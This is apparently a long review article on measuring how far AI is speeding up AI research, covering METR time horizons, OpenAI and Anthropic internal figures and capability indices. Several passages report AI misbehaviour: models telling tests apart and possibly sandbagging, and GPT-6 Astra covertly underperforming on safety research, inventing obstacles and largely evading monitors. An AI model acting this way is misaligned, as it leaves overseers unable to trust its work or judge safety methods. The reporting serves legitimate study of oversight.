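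Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

METR also says in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that the tasks are long. Timing one person on a week-long task costs a week of a skilled worker's pay, and METR would ideally time several people, some of whom would fail. Estimating the time is cheaper but less reliable. Judgement is even harder to measure, because an expert has to read each answer and experts may disagree.

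Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability. A model's score would be too low if it held back on ability tests and too high if it tricked the scoring. METR has been improving its automated checks for both.

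### How reliable the time horizons are

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated the results after allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting the people who tried and failed raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, even an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by only about four months.

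The choice of tasks has a bigger effect on the growth rate. When METR enlarged its set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. METR thought the new ones probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models pass more of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) found an error in its curve-fitting. Correcting it cut the latest models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

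The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend in time horizons overstates how much they improved in that period. This effect does not inflate the growth since then.

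Some models may have seen the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that about a third of the tasks METR used from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, have solutions in the models' training data, and that nearly two-thirds carry some risk of this. A model that remembers a solution can pass without being able to solve a similar new problem. This would raise scores on some tasks but not others, making the fitted curve hard to interpret. Transformer considers the human timings an even bigger problem.

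Companies can also train on similar tasks without copying any answers. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was trying to improve at both. The range of task lengths that mattered most at the time contained just 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would have lengthened the time horizon a lot. This is a good reason not to apply the trend to office work in general, but it's a weaker objection to applying it to self-improvement, because machine-learning engineering is a large part of the work that AI would have to take over.

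Time horizons can be far shorter outside software. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike much real work, METR's usual tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score.

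SWE-bench is a popular benchmark made from real software problems. An agent succeeds if its change to the code passes a set of automated tests. METR asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept changes that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. Passing the tests shows that the code works, but maintainers also care whether other people can read it and build on it. METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would. The study dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

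Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such differences make forecasts based on time horizons badly misleading. He compares time horizons from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own staff's work. For the best models in September 2026, he calculates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores. This is 133 times OpenAI's real-world figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

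These ratios are uncertain. Naam converted a general capabilities index into time horizons, so an error in the conversion would affect every ratio. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. If a quarter of real requests were impossible or too vague, no model could reach 80% even on the shortest tasks, and its 80% time horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models are much further ahead. Still, only a very large correction would close a 33-fold gap, and the direction of the gap fits METR's own findings on messy work.

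### Trials with programmers

Time horizons measure AI working alone, but people and AI still do most AI research together. In 2025, METR studied people working with AI in a randomized trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on real software tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. This prevented them from using AI only on the tasks that suit it, which would have made AI look more useful than it is.

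The developers were slower with AI, by 19% according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026), an automated summary of METR's website. AXRP's host pointed out to Rein that they were also bad at judging how much AI had helped them. That is a reason to be careful with surveys in which programmers estimate how much AI raises their own productivity.

METR repeated the exercise with newer models and reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these probably do make developers materially faster. But by then AI had become so useful that it undermined the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

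Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves a quarter of the total time. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure no benefit.

Many developers had also started to run several agents at once. If three agents work in parallel and each takes 90 minutes on a task that would take the developer an hour by hand, each task takes 50% longer, but all three are finished in 90 minutes instead of three hours. A trial that times each task separately would record this as a slowdown.

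The 2025 result therefore does not hold for current models. The follow-up supports a real speed-up but doesn't establish its size, and even the models it tested are now many months old. METR has looked for other methods. In one analysis, Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR's own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. Such records cover work that people chose to give to AI, some of which they might never have done by hand.

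### Tests closer to AI research

The task with the scrambled embeddings comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that METR designed to resemble work at an AI company. Solving them requires understanding how neural networks behave as well as writing code, so they are better evidence about AI research than ordinary programming puzzles. But someone has already chosen each problem, confirmed that it has a solution and written a program to score it. METR includes these problems in its time horizon tasks, and by early 2026 the latest models could do nearly all of that set.

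Training races leave more of the choices to participants. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Anyone can check a new record by running the code. METR has sorted the contributions by whether people or agents made them, to see what such public challenges can show about the automation of AI research.

A new record is strong evidence that a person or an agent has found a real improvement, since the answer could not have been in any training data. Reproducing an old record is much weaker evidence, because the winning code is public. The race also involves the complete cycle of research on a small scale, since a participant has an idea, runs an experiment, reads the result and tries again.

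The models in the speedrun are tiny, however, and the value of many improvements depends on a model's size. A company making a leading model therefore has to decide which results from small models justify an expensive trial at full size. An agent can succeed in the speedrun by trying a great many ideas because a failed experiment uses very little compute, but at full size each mistake could use up weeks of computing time.

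### Whether AI can choose what to work on

In nearly all of these tests, people choose the problem. Nobody has properly tested whether AI can decide what is worth doing, so the results leave room to doubt that it could run a research programme. METR's task of designing new tests came close to testing this, and the models failed it.

Research judgement is very difficult to test properly. To find out whether a research direction was good, someone has to pursue it for months, and even then it may have succeeded or failed by luck. Research judgement is also difficult to train, because reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately, but is much harder to apply when success is slow to appear or hard to define. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in benchmark results was concentrated in programming and mathematics,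 and warned that other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. On this view, even rapid growth in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete will not produce good research judgement.

A low level of ability today may not last long. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting points. If the time horizon for judgement were a hundred times shorter than the one for software and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's software level in about two years. But METR measured those other fields with tasks that have definite answers. For judgement, a score of no useful designs gives a starting point but no growth rate, so the calculation shows only how fast judgement could improve if the same pattern applied.

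A second reply is that people could keep choosing the research directions while AI did the rest, so AI wouldn't need good judgement. If choosing took a tenth of researchers' time, the same staff could complete up to ten times as many projects, given enough compute for the experiments, before choosing took up all their time.

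## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about AI in their own research

METR tests AI on problems chosen in advance, but OpenAI and Anthropic can see what happens when their own staff give AI real research to do. Both companies began publishing figures on this in 2026. Outsiders can't collect such data and can check very little of it, since each company decides what to count and what to release. In a July note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

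### How much OpenAI's agents work

OpenAI released a first set of figures on September 6 and a second on November 18. At the start of the year, its median researcher used coding agents only modestly. The table compares mid-August with October. The October numbers come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

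| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The dollar figures for the agents' work are based on the prices outside customers pay, so they don't show what OpenAI itself spent. OpenAI says part of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models and from changes in the software around them. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

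Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but this doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents a researcher starts and all the agents that those agents start. The total includes time spent on failed work. Three agents might each spend a day on a different fix for the same bug, and the researcher would keep only one. Somebody also has to read what the agents produce.

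Progress wouldn't triple even if every agent-hour were as valuable as an hour of a researcher's time, because experiments also need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Adding 3.1 equally good agent-workdays to each human workday makes total labour 4.1 times as large. With compute unchanged, progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If an agent-workday were worth a third of a human workday, labour would double and progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but any formula in which compute matters gives a speed-up smaller than the increase in labour.

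OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these usage figures because of bottlenecks elsewhere in research, and it doesn't claim a threefold speed-up either. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not be the only cause.

Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from how OpenAI's researchers get technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers had evidently found agents useful enough to stop asking people. But these questions were about fixing technical problems, so the decline is only weak evidence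 of who comes up with the research ideas.

### How often the agents succeed

In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. This suggests a 50% time horizon (the length of task that agents complete half the time) of perhaps two or three hours on real research work, compared with about a working week for the best models on METR's tasks.

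OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. In its September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison. Leaving out uncertain cases probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because they do best on work with a clear right answer. Requiring success without any help makes them look less capable. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

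OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that agents always complete half of the easy tasks and a tenth of the hard ones. If easy tasks went from about a third of the total to nine-tenths, the success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, particularly as OpenAI found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, although OpenAI's figures can't show how much.

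Success also varies with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the inference and serving code that runs finished models. Companies pursuing self-improvement would want to automate this second kind of work early, because better serving code lets the same chips run more AI agents doing research.

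High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August, even though their use had grown in every category of research. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is right, AI has begun to contribute to the part of research where it was weakest in METR's tests. But the account comes from OpenAI's own staff, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from a decisive suggestion to a useful summary.

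Naam sees the same data as evidence against fast takeoff forecasts. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. But agents can improve a great deal on long tasks while still completing fewer than 80% of fairly short ones, so this slow growth is compatible with the doubling in the two-to-four-hour group. His measure is more useful for estimating when people could stop checking the work than for estimating how much the agents speed it up.

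### Anthropic's figures on code and automation

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's main publication on the subject, appeared in June. It reports that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

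Faster coding has also shifted the delay to code review. Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past incidents at claude.ai, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them in advance.

Anthropic's records cover more than code. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. OpenAI used a different standard, so the 76% doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's.

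Anthropic also gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

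Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a colleague had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the human's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%, but the human had chosen poorly in every case. In 127 other moments where the human's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of comparisons. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but this test covers only the next step in an investigation that a person has already chosen.

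In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes how it works in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's automation scale. The index weights tasks by human working time.

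| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI works fully autonomously | none |
| AI leads: it does most of the task from a general request, under supervision | about 26% |
| AI collaborates | at least 64% |
| Less AI involvement, or none | under 10% |

Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% six months later. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the rise doesn't mean that their share of the effort fell by a quarter. The size of the rise also depends on where the rating model draws the line between leading and collaborating. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it. Claude models also do the rating, so an error in how they judge their own contribution would affect the whole index.

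Anthropic's 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the research work it measured, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. A company could have a high success rate but automate little of its research if its staff delegated only a few suitable tasks.

### What staff believe AI adds

None of these figures measures the labour uplift. To estimate it, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

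In May, METR criticised Anthropic's survey for its sample size, wording and miscalibrated answers. A larger sample would reduce random error in the median, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most respondents share, like the programmers' misjudgements in METR's 2025 trial.

The wording matters because AI changes which work people do. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but without AI nobody would have spent that long on it. An employee who counts the fixes as four years of output will report a very large uplift, while one who counts only work they would have done without AI may report none. Anthropic tried to exclude this extra work in its question, but respondents had to make the correction in their heads.

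Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall progress would double if AI made researchers' work about 5x as fast, and says the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Anthropic has said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it observes, which would be about 40x if the observed uplift is 4x. A true uplift of 4x would therefore bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace on Redwood's estimate, but leave it far from doubling on its own.

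OpenAI took a more indirect approach, asking 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, agents multiply labour by about 1.7, much less than Anthropic's figure of four. The comparison is loose, since respondents may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, and many people would hesitate to give up colleagues. Still, the question had respondents compare AI with something whose value they know.

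Experiments would be better evidence than either survey. In a pilot published on November 30, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of data). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the comparison was with Opus 4.6, the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. The design also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's earlier trial, since participants don't have to work without AI and don't choose which tasks to submit. But the task has a clear numerical goal, and a speed-up on it may not carry over to research that lacks one.

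### Whether automated research would also make AI safe

OpenAI gives safety as one of its reasons for automating research. An automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, so safety research might speed up along with the rest of AI research.

In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in safety research: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production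 models.

OpenAI's experience has been less encouraging. In November, it reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was presented as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

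OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Refusing openly would also have done much less damage, because staff can give a refused task to somebody else, but if a model quietly does poor work, they may conclude that a promising safety method has failed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A success rate wouldn't reveal it either, because it counts failure on a task the model could have done the same as failure on one it couldn't.

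This weakens the hope that automated research will make AI safe, but doesn't rule it out. Not all capable models have the problem, and a company can repeat the matched comparison on each new one. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it can't be sure that the next model won't have it. If a company relies on AI for both kinds of research, its models' capabilities could grow faster than its ability to control them.

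### What companies could publish and still don't

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes several measures that companies could track. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital such as compute instead of staff, which should rise as AI replaces human labour. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would show where people are still needed. The paper also proposes that companies count incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, and track whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

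OpenAI's November report compares agent use with the cost of human labour and shows where researchers spend their time. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, though OpenAI partly attributes this to new hires and to staff who moved over after a security incident in July. Anthropic reports how it allocates compute. Safety work received about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less compute than training large models, so this share understates the effort.

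Oversight is harder to judge from the published numbers. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once in August, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, and GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance shows that the second is possible. The number of planted violations the monitors catch would be more informative.

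The companies also lack common definitions, so nobody can say which is further along, and they don't report on a regular schedule. OpenAI gave no date for its next update. Neither company has published a randomized measurement of labour uplift among its own researchers. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that when METR inspected the company this autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

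Even complete records of agents, tasks and staff would describe only what goes into research, not whether the models are improving faster as a result. The companies have started to release data on how fast their models are improving too. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. OpenAI had published its own loss history in November.

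## Measured changes in the pace of AI progress

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster. Two sets of measurements published in November 2026 suggest that they are. METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining ability about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss shows an even sharper change in pace in early 2026. Neither set shows the cause, and other things changed at both companies around the time AI took on more of the research.

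### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, which a small team did over about 11 weeks between mid-August and late October. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models and credits for using them.

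METR's team saw far more than outsiders usually do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data, employee surveys and roughly 15 interviews. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models, so it relied heavily on results that Anthropic had recorded.

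METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. When the pace first picked up, in late 2025, other factors probably played a larger part.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Davidson notes that Anthropic also redacted the details of what else sped up progress in late 2025. Readers can therefore examine the size of the acceleration, but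 they have to take METR's view of the cause largely on trust.

The full evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure.

### How a capabilities index measures pace

METR's main public chart uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Measuring pace over several years requires such an index because a test that was hard in 2024 may be too easy in 2026. Once every model gets nearly full marks, the scores can't show whether progress has sped up. An index combines many overlapping tests into one scale, much as a school could compare two pupils who sat different exams by looking at other pupils who sat both.

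Epoch AI described this kind of calculation in April 2026, for an index of mathematics benchmarks that it built to be comparable with ECI. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. On a question where a is 1 and b is 0, models with abilities of 0, 1, and 2 have a 50%, 73%, and 88% chance of success, respectively. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

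On such a scale, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same amount of progress as going from 73% to 88% only because the formula makes them equal. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, so a different but equally reasonable formula could give a different ratio. Single scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about half a year of progress at the recent growth rate of 14 points a year.

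AECI has a large advantage over public indices because Anthropic can apply it to models it hasn't released. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace of progress was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this argument but considered it valid until METR's chart added the unreleased models.

### How large the speed-up is

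Using AECI, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic has progressed about 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. According to Lorica, other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. What used to be a year's progress would take Anthropic about 11 months at the low end of that range and about four months at the high end. The low-end speedup would be hard to notice without careful measurement.

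The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had already given higher figures in its documents.

The estimate also depends on whether the chart shows a steeper line or a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to influence research raises that figure to 1.69. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope fits the points well.

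| Estimate for Anthropic | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its document on Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in its document on a Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| METR, from AECI | 1.9 |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 to 1.69 |

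A one-time jump in capability may not be repeated, so it doesn't necessarily show a lasting acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted earlier in 2026 that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. If its models had been gaining 15 points a year and a much larger model added 7 points at once, they would gain 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, and then return to gaining 15 a year.

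dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. In that case the acceleration would itself be growing, as it should if better models make research faster and faster research makes better models. dprkay adds that the points are noisy enough for a single straight line, or a smooth curve, to be the truth.

Anthropic's published safety framework sets out which safeguards different levels of AI ability require. One of its thresholds is AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to it, if AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible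 that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### Whether AI caused it

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is fairly confident in ruling out one rival explanation for the acceleration, that compute had started to grow faster. Steady growth could not explain a steeper trend, because Anthropic's training compute had been growing all along and the old trend already reflects that.

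More or better research would then have to explain most of the change, but that research need not come from AI. METR's public version quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay found that two of them credit hiring. One ranks it first among the causes, and the other puts it in the top two. Like compute, hiring explains a steeper trend only if it has sped up. Anthropic redacted another researcher's favoured explanation, so readers know only that it is something other than AI.

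Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers for the company's overall progress to be twice as fast. A model's ability depends on what Cotra calls effective compute, the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If chips and algorithms had each contributed half of past progress, and the contribution from chips stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

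If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of about 10 but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

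Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. But the median answer in Anthropic's March survey was only four. Newer models may account for part of the difference. If the real uplift is well below ten, however, something else must have contributed to the doubling.

Tadepalli proposes that the missing contribution is compute for research, not for training the final models. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the labour uplift, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50%.

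A rough calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. When both grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. If labour and compute together account for METR's 80%, labour alone accounts for 44%. The same assumption lowers the uplift that Cotra's argument requires. If experiment compute rises along with labour, making progress on algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes only 2 to 3 times as much of each, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. That increase in labour is close to what the March survey reported.

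Tadepalli's argument concerns Anthropic's incentive to shift its chips in this way and doesn't establish that it did so. Even if it did, AI could still be the underlying cause, because AI would have made the extra experiments worth running. Whether the acceleration depends on ever more experiments matters more for what happens next. If it does, it would be easier to slow down and more likely to slow down by itself, because chips are slow to produce.

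It is hard to weigh this against METR's tentative finding of no serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, because Anthropic removed the analysis of some bottlenecks, which might include a shortage of chips for experiments.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of a technique that OpenAI already had. Growth in the best ECI scores had sped up once before, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models write out their working before they answer, and companies train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since their release, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

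The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of posts begun in 2024), responded to METR's report by splitting this trend by company, and found that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. OpenAI's models then led the field for a while, so the field's best scores also rose faster. Anthropic's rate of progress stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. This change is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without AECI or any unreleased models.

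Each company's pace of progress therefore doubled once and, as far as the sparse data show, was steady before and after. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's doubling needs a different explanation, since it could come from the same benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

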